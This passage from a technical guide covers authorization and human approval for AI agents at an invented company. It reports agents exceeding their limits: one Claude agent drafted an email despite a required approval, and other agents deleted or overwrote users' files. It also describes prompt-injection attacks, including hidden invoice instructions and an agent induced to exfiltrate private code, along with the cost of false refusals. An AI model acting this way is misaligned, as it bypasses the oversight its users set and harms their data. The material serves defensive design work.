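6. The finance system checks the credential and prepares the payment to the bank account it has on file.
7. The policy decision point records the result and closes the task. The token service will issue no more credentials for it.

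If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to prepare a second payment, the agent's call fails at step 4 because the task is closed. An invoice for $33,000 also fails at step 4. But if someone has falsely recorded the bearings as delivered, the payment passes every check.

The finance system does its own check in step 6 in case an attacker gets around the policy decision point. Microsoft advises that every downstream system recheck the role and scope on each call instead of trusting the software that sent it. Orrin's finance system would therefore refuse a call that came directly from the agent's server without a credential.

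If the policy decision point fails, no requests go through. Orrin can accept this for payments, which can usually wait an hour, but it needs staff who can take over password resets.

### How a decision made at startup goes stale

Checking an agent's permissions before each action takes account of changes made during the day, although loading them once at startup is simpler. Suppose the accounts-payable agent loads the list of approved suppliers at 6:00, and at 11:00 the purchasing department suspends one of them, Halden, for suspected fraud. If the agent still relies on the morning's list when it processes Halden's invoice at 14:00, it prepares the payment. A policy decision point that reads Halden's record at 14:00 refuses the payment.

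Short-lived tokens reduce this problem but don't remove it. Surapani and colleagues point out that a task may end while its token is still valid, or a token may expire halfway through a task. The agent then has to get a new token, and the token service may have no record of what the first one was for. Orrin therefore puts the task number in each token and renews a token only while that task is open.

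The agent's situation can also change while every record stays the same. Surapani and colleagues note that a call that is proper as the first step of a task may be improper as the fiftieth. For example, once the service-desk agent has read an old ticket that an outsider wrote, anything it does next may result from an injected instruction.

An agent can have more access than it needs even when each authorization decision is correct. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each action correctly from maintaining least privilege over a whole task. If an agent reads a purchase order at 9:02 but keeps access until 9:30, the original decision was correct, but the agent doesn't need the remaining 28 minutes of access. The single-use credential avoids this problem for payments. Orrin lets read permission last until the task closes, because requiring a new credential at every step would slow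 the agent down.

Permissions tend to grow over months. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role. Later, when the agent also has to fix the problems it finds, the team gives it more write access than it needs.

### Who decides what a task needs

Step 1 assumed that Orrin already knew which tools and values the task required. The simplest approach is for an administrator to specify them. Microsoft recommends roles built around small units of work, such as "create a draft ticket", with higher permissions that last only as long as a particular workflow. People can read and test such roles, and messages to the agent cannot change them. But an administrator has to foresee each kind of task, and a role that covers many tasks gives each one more permissions than it needs.

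A model can instead predict the permissions from the text of each request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this on 600 invented requests from six departments of an invented company. The requests and the overall design came from Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. Each request had a list of the permissions it needed, out of 15 possible permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The agent received a permission only if its department's role allowed it, the model predicted that the task needed it, and no rule forbade it in combination with another permission.

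Noyan compared three predictors on 100 requests that had played no part in training:

| Predictor | Requests given too much | Requests given too little |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics on words and word pairs | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, shown six examples | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on the other 500 requests | 23% | 21% |

RoBERTa-large is small enough for a company to run on its own computers, and training it took about fourteen minutes. It granted less access than Claude Haiku but blocked more work.

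Noyan also measured how much unnecessary power the system removed. Each permission was worth 1, 2 or 3 points according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions held 31 points. Department roles alone removed 27.9% of the points. The trained predictor alone removed 84.2%, and the two together removed 84.4%.

The gap between 27.9% and 84.4% strongly supports fitting permissions to tasks instead of departments. But the measure counts every removed permission as a gain, even one the task needed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. The last 0.2 points came entirely from two requests where the role removed something necessary. The excess that remained is a fairer measure, and at the setting Noyan recommends, the predictor gave each request an average of only 0.53 points too much.

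All 600 requests were legitimate, so the experiment did not test requests written by an attacker. The predictor would probably grant whatever permissions a convincing request called for. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a partial defence for coding agents, in which the system predicts the permissions before the agent has seen any file or tool output. Neither the agent nor any sub-agents can exceed those permissions at any point in the task.

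That order works for Orrin's service desk, where Ruth's message arrives before the agent looks up old tickets. It works less well for accounts payable, because the work begins with an email from outside the company. If a model chose the permissions after reading Halden's invoice, Halden could influence the choice, so Orrin takes the limits from the purchase order.

The remaining approach starts from the OAuth scopes that services already offer. MiniScope, a system for agents that call tools, identifies which scopes include others. For example, "read and write files" includes "read files", so a task that only reads needs only the smaller scope. When several sets of scopes would do, MiniScope assigns weights and calculates which set has the lowest total, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

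The set of permissions scored as least risky may not be the safest. Suppose a task requires reading one message, and the mail service offers either "read all mail" or "read and delete mail in one folder". Neither scope includes the other, so the choice depends on how someone has weighted the risk of reading against the risk of deleting.

Scopes can also be far too coarse, and calculating the least access a task needs cannot produce a narrower scope than the service offers. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project, which takes two read-only tools. If the user signs in with an older type of token and the "repo" scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project the user can reach.

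Orrin combines the methods. Its administrators define about a dozen task types, such as "join a group" and "pay an invoice against an order", and specify the tools and arguments each type allows. On the service desk, a model chooses the task type from the employee's message. If it chooses wrongly, the agent can still do only what both the chosen type and the employee's own rights allow. For outside services, Orrin requests the narrowest scope available and relies on the policy decision point to enforce the remaining limits.

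### Hiding tools until a fact is present

Permissions based on task type give an agent the same tools from beginning to end. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes risk-aware causal gating, which changes the tools the agent can see at every step. Each tool's description lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces and its risk. A risky tool also has an authorizing fact, which the system must record before the agent can see the tool. For "send email", for example, that fact could be "recipient confirmed".

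At each step, the software looks for the best route from the known facts to the goal. It scores a route by adding the number of tools to a penalty for risk:

*score = number of tools + λ × total risk*

Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4, and the company chooses λ, the weight it gives to risk. The software then shows the agent only the next tools on the best route. It leaves out any risky tool if the fact needed to authorize it is missing. If no tools remain, it offers one that can establish the missing fact. If no such tool exists, it stops and asks for a person.

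Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on 182 simulated office tasks with 100 tools. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent had authority to use it, or when the task never needed it. The test agent was a simple program that followed any injected instruction if it could see the tool the instruction required.

| Tools shown to the agent | Average risky tools visible | Injected calls that succeeded |
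|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Every tool whose inputs were ready | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next tool on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-aware gating, with λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all five methods, so hiding tools did not lower its success rate here. But when λ was set to 0.5, the software chose short routes through tools that it then had to hide, and half of the tasks that needed a risky tool failed.

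Iyer and Suresh Babu repeated the tests in the last two rows with seven commercial and open models. Every model made the risky call in exactly 25% of trials under the shortest-route method and in none under risk-aware gating. The results were uniform because of the test's design. A quarter of the 80 tasks contained a risky shortcut, and an agent can't call a tool that the software has withheld.

The method's protection depends on where the authorizing facts come from. If the text of an email can set "recipient confirmed", an attacker can write that text and bypass the protection, as Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge. Some of the facts in their own test are weak; for example, reading a file is enough to establish that its deletion is approved. The method also doesn't check a tool's arguments once the tool becomes visible, so an agent allowed to send an email could still send the wrong one.

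Orrin's invocation rule for payments is a simple version of the same idea. The policy decision point itself records that the agent has read the purchase order and the delivery record, so the agent can't create this record by claiming to have read them.

### The cost of false refusals

The main objection to tight limits is that nobody can predict everything an agent will need. Suppose Ruth asks to join Pricing-Read, and the agent discovers that the sales department replaced that group last week. To finish the job, the agent has to look up who owns the new group, as a human assistant would, but the task type "join a group" doesn't allow that.

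Noyan's results support the objection. Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of requests without a permission they needed and have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that roughly nine in ten of the permissions it grants are necessary. No setting met both conditions. RoBERTa-large left 21% of requests without a needed permission at the recommended setting, and 23% when the department roles also applied. Claude Haiku reduced this to 10%, but its precision fell to about 0.70.

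The fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions sometimes blocked legitimate tasks. One rule removed web access from any agent that could also read files uploaded by users, because such an agent might send private data out. The rules blocked no additional work when applied after the trained predictor. When Noyan switched the predictor off and applied them to each department's full role, they blocked 6.0% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22.2% in security and 31.1% in data and analytics.

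Of those 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need the forbidden combination. The agent held both permissions only because its department did. A rule that blocked either permission only after the agent had used the other would in principle have allowed those 56 tasks, though Noyan did not test this.

Orrin can estimate the cost of false refusals with the formula for reviews. Suppose the service-desk agent handles 200 requests a day and 21% of them lack a permission. If an employee spends three minutes on each of those at $60 an hour, the 42 interruptions cost $126 a day, not counting the time people spend waiting. If one request in a thousand is harmful and the limits stop half of those, the limits save money only if a harmful request costs more than about $1,260 on average. All the figures except the 21% are invented, but they show that tight limits can cost more than they save on minor actions.

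Permissions that are too tight can also weaken security. Microsoft warns that teams grant an administrator's role to get a stalled pilot moving and never narrow it afterward. Surapani and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure false refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the number of attacks stopped.

### Asking for more during the task

The first guess doesn't have to be right. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the Model Context Protocol recommends that an agent start with minimal scopes and request more when it needs them. In Ruth's case, the agent asks for permission to look up the new group's owner, and the policy decision point grants it because any employee may see that information.

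If the policy decision point could decide nine out of ten such requests by itself, the 42 daily interruptions would fall to about four. The limits would then pay for themselves at about $126 per harmful request instead of $1,260. This assumes that the limits still stop half of the harmful requests, which is doubtful if extra permissions are too easy to get, because an agent following an injected instruction can request them as easily as one helping Ruth.

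Parkinson and colleagues propose an elastic scheme that aims to let an agent obtain temporary extra permissions, which use up increasing amounts of a budget that refills over time. The agent always has a small baseline of permissions, and its owner sets an outer limit, called the envelope, on the extra ones it can obtain. A ceiling forbids certain combinations altogether, most importantly access to untrusted text and sensitive data together with a way to send or change things. Each extra permission expires, in their example after 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all its extra permissions.

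The cost per minute is:

*cost = s × (sum of h × w for each borrowed permission)*

Here *w* is the power of the permission, scored 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *s* rises as the agent gets closer to the forbidden combination, from 1.5 when one of its three elements is present to 3 when two are. The factor *h* starts at 1 and grows when the agent makes many requests in a short time.

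For example, a coding agent is repairing a failing program in a public project, where outsiders can write comments. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write permission raises the total power to 4 and brings in a second element, so the rate rises to 3 × 4 = 12 units a minute, or about 14 after the increase for repeated requests. If the agent reads for six minutes, then reads and writes for six more before giving both permissions back, it uses 93 units. It uses 240 if it borrows both permissions at the start and keeps them for 20 minutes.

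The paper also describes an agent that obeys an injected instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets temporary access to eight private projects, but its remaining allowance is too small for a ninth. When it tries to publish the code, the ceiling blocks it. The ceiling also blocks a later attempt, after the agent has lost access to the private code, because the system keeps a record of what the agent could read earlier in the session.

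These figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence that it works. Nobody has yet tested whether agents would respond sensibly to the prices. The labelling experiment on Qwen3.5-397B suggests that prices alone might mainly delay the use of stronger permissions. Parkinson and colleagues also point out that the budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, but an agent can copy a secret file in seconds.

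The ceiling would also be a problem for Orrin. Its accounts-payable agent reads outside mail, sees confidential purchase orders and prepares payments, a combination the ceiling forbids. Orrin could comply by leaving the matching and the payment to an ordinary program, as described earlier.

For now, Orrin lets agents borrow extra permissions but does not put prices on them. The policy decision point automatically grants requests to read information that any employee may see. It refuses requests in tier 4 and holds all others for a person to review. If the agent has already read text from outside the company, a person also reviews the read requests that would otherwise be granted automatically.

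Each month, Mei reviews the permissions the service-desk agent had to request. If it asked to look up the group's owner in most of its "join a group" tasks, she can add that permission to the task type. Parkinson and colleagues recommend a similar review but caution that frequent use shows only that an agent needs a permission, not that the permission is safe to hold permanently. Before adding a permission, Mei checks what else it would allow.

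## Designing the approval step

Some calls pass every identity and permission check but still need a person's decision. Suppose Hanna, who joined Orrin's payroll department in November, asks the service-desk agent to add her to Payroll-Admin until 31 January because she will help with the year-end pay run. This is a tier 3 action, and Colin, the payroll manager, has to decide whether to approve it.

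In a draft standard on agent authorization, Kasselman (2026) warns against relying on a confirmation given in the agent's own interface. The confirmation is not authorization until the service that issues tokens has turned it into a grant that other systems can verify. If Colin just typed "yes" to the agent in the company chat, the directory's only evidence of his decision would be a message from the agent.

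### From the held call to the change

1. Hanna signs in again with her hardware key. The agent's software sends the call "add to group" with her employee number, the group Payroll-Admin and the end date.
2. The policy decision point confirms that payroll staff may ask for this group, then holds the call. It saves the arguments under a new transaction number, where the agent can't edit them.
3. A separate program writes the approval request from the saved arguments and Orrin's own records.
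4. The policy decision point looks up the group's owner and sends the request to Colin. The agent has no say in who approves, because an injected instruction could then pick someone careless.
5. Colin opens the request on Orrin's approval page and authenticates afresh with his own key.
6. He approves or refuses, and gives a reason. Payroll-Admin needs two approvers, so Ines, who runs IT security, does the same.
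7. If both approve, the token service issues a just-in-time credential that contains the transaction number and the saved arguments. It works once and expires after 60 seconds.
8. The policy decision point checks that Hanna still works in payroll and that the agent is still active. It compares the held call with the credential and sends both to the directory, which adds Hanna to the group.

### Why the approval covers one exact call

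If the credential recorded only that Colin had approved "a change to Payroll-Admin", an agent that misread an old ticket could use it to add Leo. The approval must therefore cover every argument and become void if any argument changes.

An exception for changes that reduce a request is risky because a reduction is hard to define. If the agent drops the end date, the call has fewer arguments but gives Hanna permanent access. A payment of $49,000 is smaller than the approved $50,000, but it may be for a different invoice. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell note in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that no standard method can compare two arbitrary requests, because the meaning of each field depends on the system that uses it. Orrin's policy decision point therefore accepts only an exact match. It compares employee numbers and bank account numbers rather than names, since two people can be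 called Leo Marsh.

Because of this strictness, the clerk has to approve a payment again even if the supplier corrects the invoice by only one cent. Orrin runs its fixed rules before it sends a request to anyone, so it catches most such errors before a person has spent time on them.

The approval's expiry limits how much can change between the decision and the action. In that time, Hanna might move to sales, or someone might connect another application to the group. Limiting an approval to a single use matters more for payments, because paying Halden Bearings twice costs $31,000, while adding Hanna to the group twice has no effect.

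Orrin can also include a signature from Colin's key in the evidence. Instead of sending the key a purely random number, Orrin's page can send one calculated from the saved arguments and a random value, so that Colin's signature covers the call itself. This partly meets NIST's aim of tying an agent's actions to a person's authorization. But the key has no screen, so Colin still depends on the page to show him what he is signing.

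### Standards that can carry an approval

OAuth Rich Authorization Requests, the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, adds a field called `authorization_details` to requests and tokens. An ordinary scope might permit "make payments", while this field can specify 123.50 euros, the payee and the payee's account number. The token service shows these details to the person, asks for consent and passes the approved details to the system that will act. For Hanna's request, the field could contain:

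| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| `type` | Group membership |
| `actions` | Add |
| `locations` | Orrin's directory |
| `group` | Payroll-Admin |
| `member` | Employee 4471 |
| `until` | 31 January |

The standard defines the first three parts, and Orrin defines the others. The token service must refuse a request that contains a part it doesn't recognise. The standard gives programs no way to discover which parts a system expects. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one. Requests can pass through the user's browser, where the user could alter them. Orrin avoids this by sending them directly from the policy decision point to the token service.

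*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to ask for approval on a second device. A program contacts the sign-in service and identifies the person whose approval it needs. The service replies with a request number and an expiry time, then prompts that person, usually on a phone. The program checks back every few seconds, or waits to be notified, until the person approves or refuses or the time runs out. The request number is good for only one successful approval. An attacker who controls the laptop where the request began can't use it to approve the request on the phone.

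The phone can show a short code that also appears where the request began, so the person can check that the two match. Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs* limit the code to eight characters, which is too short to describe an action. But Lodderstedt and colleagues allow a backchannel request to include `authorization_details`, so the phone can also show the group, the employee and the end date.

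The expiry of requests is a harder limit. Ping Identity's requests expire after two minutes by default and five at most, but Colin may be in a meeting for an hour. Orrin therefore keeps the approval request open on its own page and starts the phone prompt only when Colin is ready to decide. Kasselman also points out that the backchannel exchange begins with a request from the client program, which fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises partway through a task.

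*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequence for that situation. The target system refuses the call and returns a signed description of it, which the agent must pass on unchanged. The token service finds the right approver, obtains a decision and issues a token with the approved details, which the target system checks when the agent tries again. At Orrin, the policy decision point could sign the description on the directory's behalf.

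The May draft of *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) describes the final check in more detail. The transaction number, the operation and the identity of whoever attempted it must all match, and the token must not have expired. The target system should also refuse to accept the token a second time if the action has a high impact or if repeating it would have further effects. The draft cautions that "accepted for processing" does not mean "approved", a distinction that a careless programmer could miss. The June version is still a proposal and expires on 27 December 2026, so Orrin can copy the design but probably can't buy a ready-made implementation.

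### Who approves

The owner of the business process should approve the action, because that person can judge whether it makes sense. Colin knows whether Hanna is working on the pay run. Mei, who runs the service desk, could confirm that Hanna's account exists but not that she needs to see salaries.

The requester can't be the approver. If Colin asked for the access himself, the request would go to the finance director. Orrin has to enforce this rule itself, since Rosomakho and colleagues allow the approver to be the person the agent is acting for. Built-in confirmation features may not help. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* explains that the confirmation feature in Amazon Bedrock Agents, its service for building agents, works best when the application's user is also the approver. When the reviewer is someone else, AWS suggests a workflow that pauses until an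 approval application reports the decision.

An agent can't approve the request either, even if it had no part in making it. An automated review may refuse a call before Colin sees it, but it can't approve the call for him.

Orrin requires two approvers for its most serious tier 3 actions, changes to Payroll-Admin and payments above $200,000. The payment limit uses the earlier invented numbers, with the first clerk refusing half of the harmful payments. If a second clerk refused half of the remaining harmful payments, the extra review would pay for itself on payments above 5.20 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about $20,800. But a second clerk who knows that a colleague has already approved a payment may barely look at it. If the second clerk caught only 5% of the harmful payments the first had missed, the break-even point would be about $208,000.

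Orrin plans for the worse figure and tries to beat it. The second approver decides without seeing the first decision, and the two check different things. Colin considers whether Hanna needs the access. Ines checks whether anyone has recently recovered Hanna's account and whether the agent has read text from outside the company.

### What the request shows

AWS recommends that a review request include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the task. The agent's description of its action can mislead the approver, so a separate component should describe what the action would do. The table compares two versions of Hanna's request.

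| What Colin needs to know | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| The effect | `add_to_group(4471, PAYROLL-ADMIN)` | Hanna Lind will be able to read and change the pay records of all 1,200 employees until 31 January. |
| Who asked, and why | "User needs access to complete her work." | Hanna asked through the service-desk agent at 10:12, after signing in with her hardware key. She wrote: "I'm helping with the year-end pay run." Nobody has verified this reason. |
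| What Orrin can undo | Not shown | Payroll can remove Hanna at any time and correct the records she changed. It can't recover data she has copied. |
| The history | Not shown | Hanna joined payroll on 16 November and has never been in this group, which has five members. The agent read one old support ticket before making the call. |
| The choices | A large "Approve" button and a small "Deny" link | "Approve" and "Refuse" buttons of equal size. If Colin doesn't answer by 14:12, the request goes to his deputy. |

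The poor version is accurate, but Colin could approve it without realising that members can change salaries as well as read them. The good version depends on Orrin's table of groups. If someone gives Payroll-Admin a new power without updating the table, the description will be wrong even though no agent wrote it.

A request can also contain too much, since the agent's prompts, tool results and source documents might run to dozens of pages. AWS advises storing this material before notifying the reviewer, putting it behind the same sign-in as the decision, and highlighting the main factors. Colin therefore gets a one-page request with a link to the rest. Orrin also keeps a copy of that page so an investigator can later see what Colin saw.

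### Approving a plan or each step

Suppose payroll replaces its software and the agent has to move eight people into a new group. It could ask Colin to approve each move separately, or show him the whole list and ask once.

Approving the whole plan takes less of his time and shows him how the steps fit together. He would probably notice a ninth name that didn't belong, whereas a ninth separate request might look like the eight before it. Plan approval also helps with sequences of harmless steps that produce a harmful result, such as the false delivery record that led to a payment for monitors that never arrived.

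The case for approving each step is that plans change. An agent that sets up a new employee may not know the account number until it has created the account, so an early approval can't cover the exact arguments of later calls. If Colin approved only "set up the new payroll assistant", the agent would choose the new employee's groups. A plan to move people between groups can also fail halfway, leaving some in the old group and some in the new one.

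Orrin allows a single approval for a plan if the request lists every tier 3 call with its exact arguments and explains what will happen if the work stops early. The token service issues a separate single-use credential for each call when its turn comes. If one of the eight employees has left the company, the policy decision point drops the call for that employee and the others continue, but any new or altered call needs a new approval. If the agent can't know a call's arguments in advance, Colin approves that call when it arrives.

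### One-off or standing consent

With standing consent, a person approves a pattern once, and later calls that match it run without further approval. AWS considers this useful for routine work but notes that the person exercises judgment when granting consent, not at each action. It advises limiting each consent to a specific command, set of arguments or resource, and making it easy to audit and revoke. The riskiest actions should either be excluded or require a person to reconfirm consent at set intervals. AWS also warns against approving every future operation of a given type without limiting its arguments, because this removes human oversight from all operations of that type.

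Standing consent for Orrin's monthly rent would save only $60 a year, at $5 a review. The landlord, bank account and amount of $30,000 never change, so the treasury clerk makes the same decision each month. But with standing consent, the clerk would no longer be reviewing the payment if a dispute with the landlord gave Orrin a reason to withhold it. Standing consent saves significant money only on frequent actions, and most of Orrin's are in tier 2, which requires no approval.

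Orrin therefore allows no standing consents in tier 3, but it does allow them for some of the extra read permissions that the policy decision point would otherwise hold for a person to approve. For example, Mei can let the service-desk agent read one project's support tickets for a month. She can withdraw that consent at any time, even during a task.

### When nobody answers

An approval request needs a deadline, or the agent's task could wait indefinitely. AWS suggests passing an unanswered request to another reviewer or falling back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. At Orrin, Colin has four working hours to answer, and then his deputy has four more. If neither answers, the call expires.

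Refusing a request at the first deadline would be simpler, and an attacker would gain nothing by waiting for Colin's holiday. But if Colin were ill, Hanna might miss the pay run. Escalating to a deputy lets the work continue, though the deputy may know less about it. Orrin names deputies in advance and holds them to the same rules as the owner, including the ban on approving their own requests.

Blocking an action until someone approves it can be unsafe. If someone has stolen an employee's account, the thief can keep using it while a request to suspend it waits. Orrin puts a one-hour suspension requested by the security team in tier 2, so it needs no approval. Extending the suspension is in tier 3. With this split, Orrin never has to treat an unanswered request as approved.

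The agent's software also has to distinguish a refusal from an expired request. The backchannel standard and the May version of Rosomakho's draft each have separate error codes for the two cases. Hanna can ask again after a request expires, but after a refusal Orrin blocks further requests for the same person and group until the next day, even if they have a different end date. Otherwise an agent trying to finish its task could keep asking until somebody gave in.

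### What current products enforce

Commercial products fall well short of this design. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from late May to early June 2026.

| Product | When it asked the user | What the user could not control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Before every action covered by a permission | Could not approve actions in advance |
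| ChatGPT, agent mode | Never; it had no permission settings for its remote browser | Could not stop it from opening Gmail, which needed permission in chat mode |
| Codex | By default, unless the user turned on automated review | Could not choose automated review for some tools and not others |
| Claude, chat | When a tool was set to "Needs approval", but not every time | Could not turn off the automated approvals without blocking the tool |
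| Claude Cowork | Before actions such as deleting files in a folder | Could not withdraw a permission from an old session, which kept it when reopened |

The Claude result matters most for a company that relies on approval settings. Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected for that action, and the browser's log recorded that the call required no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. A draft email does little harm, but Claude skipped an approval prompt that the user had asked for.

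The researchers could not see inside the products, which change quickly, so some of the faults may since have been fixed. The products are also mainly tools for individuals and send their prompts to the person using the agent, so even a perfect prompt would let Leo approve his own request.

The research proposals handle enforcement better than later changes to permissions. Twelve of the 21 apply permissions through fixed code or a user's decision rather than a model's judgment, though none proves that its enforcement code is correct. Only six of the 21 clearly let users alter or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Just one proposal addresses malicious users in a system that several people share.

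A company therefore can't assume that an approval setting in an agent product will hold a call until someone approves it. Orrin holds the call in its own policy decision point, and its directory rejects any tier 3 change that arrives without the matching credential. If the approval prompt fails to appear, Payroll-Admin stays unchanged.

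## How well human approval works

Orrin can make a call wait until Colin decides, but he can't make Colin notice that something is wrong with the call. Requiring approval is worthwhile only if the approver refuses enough of the harmful requests. Several studies in 2026 measured how often people refuse them, but mostly tested programmers and volunteers rather than payroll managers or treasury clerks.

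### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user before running most commands. In August 2026 the company made automated review the default on several plans. A separate model now judges the agent's calls, lets safe ones run and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that supported the change.

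Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran its automated review on the same commands.

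The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, which is where the lower figure in Orrin's payment examples comes from. The automated review blocked 937, or 89%. The two sets of decisions overlapped like this:

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little to the automated review, because they refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. Orrin assumed the same rate for a second clerk who barely looks at a payment a colleague has already approved. A person who saw only the doubtful cases might do better than one who had been clicking through routine prompts, but the experiment didn't test that.

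Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated review's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even early in a session the testers approved about five dangerous commands out of six. (The simulated reviewer in Turan's capacity study, by contrast, caught everything while fresh.)

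The experiment has limits that matter for Orrin. It covered only programming, and testers lost nothing by approving a bad command in a test environment, whereas Colin would have to explain how Leo came to read everyone's salary. Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the results can't show whether a few people catch most dangerous commands or whether catching one makes a person more careful afterwards. The commands were also clearly dangerous, the kind Anthropic built its automated review to recognise. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, because fewer interruptions make its agent more useful.

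### Approval fatigue in ordinary use

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission prompts. This rate doesn't by itself show that they are careless, because if one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may just prefer another approach, so a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, but they evidently read the plans and judge them. This somewhat supports Orrin's decision to let Colin approve a list of exact calls at once.

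Many users have stopped reviewing some or all commands. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched to a mode without permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with automated review, 2.4% did.

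This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence. Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison would be skewed if the safety systems flagged one kind of session more readily than the other.

#### When nobody reviews at all

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158, the agent did confirmed harm, such as overwriting source code or erasing a home directory. Another 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated effect.

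User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt had too little information for the user to decide (a few reports had both problems). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation, but approving it lets any code in the file run. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

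People post online about disasters and seldom about approval prompts that worked, so these reports can't show how often review fails. In most of the 105 cases, nobody looked at the action beforehand. Anthropic's experiment could not reveal this kind of failure because its testers had to answer the prompt. Colin can't turn off the approval for Payroll-Admin, but he could get much the same result by touching his security key whenever the approval page appears, without checking the request.

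Zhong and colleagues propose moving most of the review to the end of the job. In the file system they built, an agent's changes stay in a holding area until the user accepts them, and the user decides in advance only about sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Orrin's payments already work similarly, because the agent only prepares them and the clerk releases them later. The approach suits access changes less well, because Hanna can't use access that is still in a holding area, and once it is live, revoking it doesn't undo her having read the salaries.

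#### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Interviewees blamed the number of prompts and tight deadlines. One said of work due in three hours, "I'm not going to read anything." Another felt that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

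About three quarters of the respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. That is mildly encouraging for Orrin, because a request to join Payroll-Admin is both rare and obviously sensitive. The extra scrutiny is less likely to help with payments, because a competent fraudster sends an invoice that the clerk expects to see.

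People probably overstate how often they check an AI's output. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) surveyed 303 people, 75.9% of whom said they often do so. The participants then did office, programming and health tasks with agents the researchers had secretly compromised, for instance by hiding an instruction in a job applicant's CV. When the only protection was a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual. An alert that interrupted the work raised this to 25.0%.

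Technical experts in that study did no better than other participants. Li and colleagues think the experts concentrated on the quality of the agent's output and trusted how it worked without checking. The participants weren't approving individual actions, so the figures don't measure how often people refuse them. Still, the results give reason to doubt that Ines will spot a misled agent just because she runs IT security.

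Salerno and colleagues also caution against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since the approver may be tired or facing a deadline. This is another reason for Orrin not to loosen a tier just because the clerk keeps approving.

### Three permission designs for everyday tasks

Yan's user study, which accompanies the work on labelling tools, used everyday actions that need no technical knowledge to understand, rather than the commands Anthropic's testers judged. After exclusions, the analysis covered 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or deleting an old timesheet.

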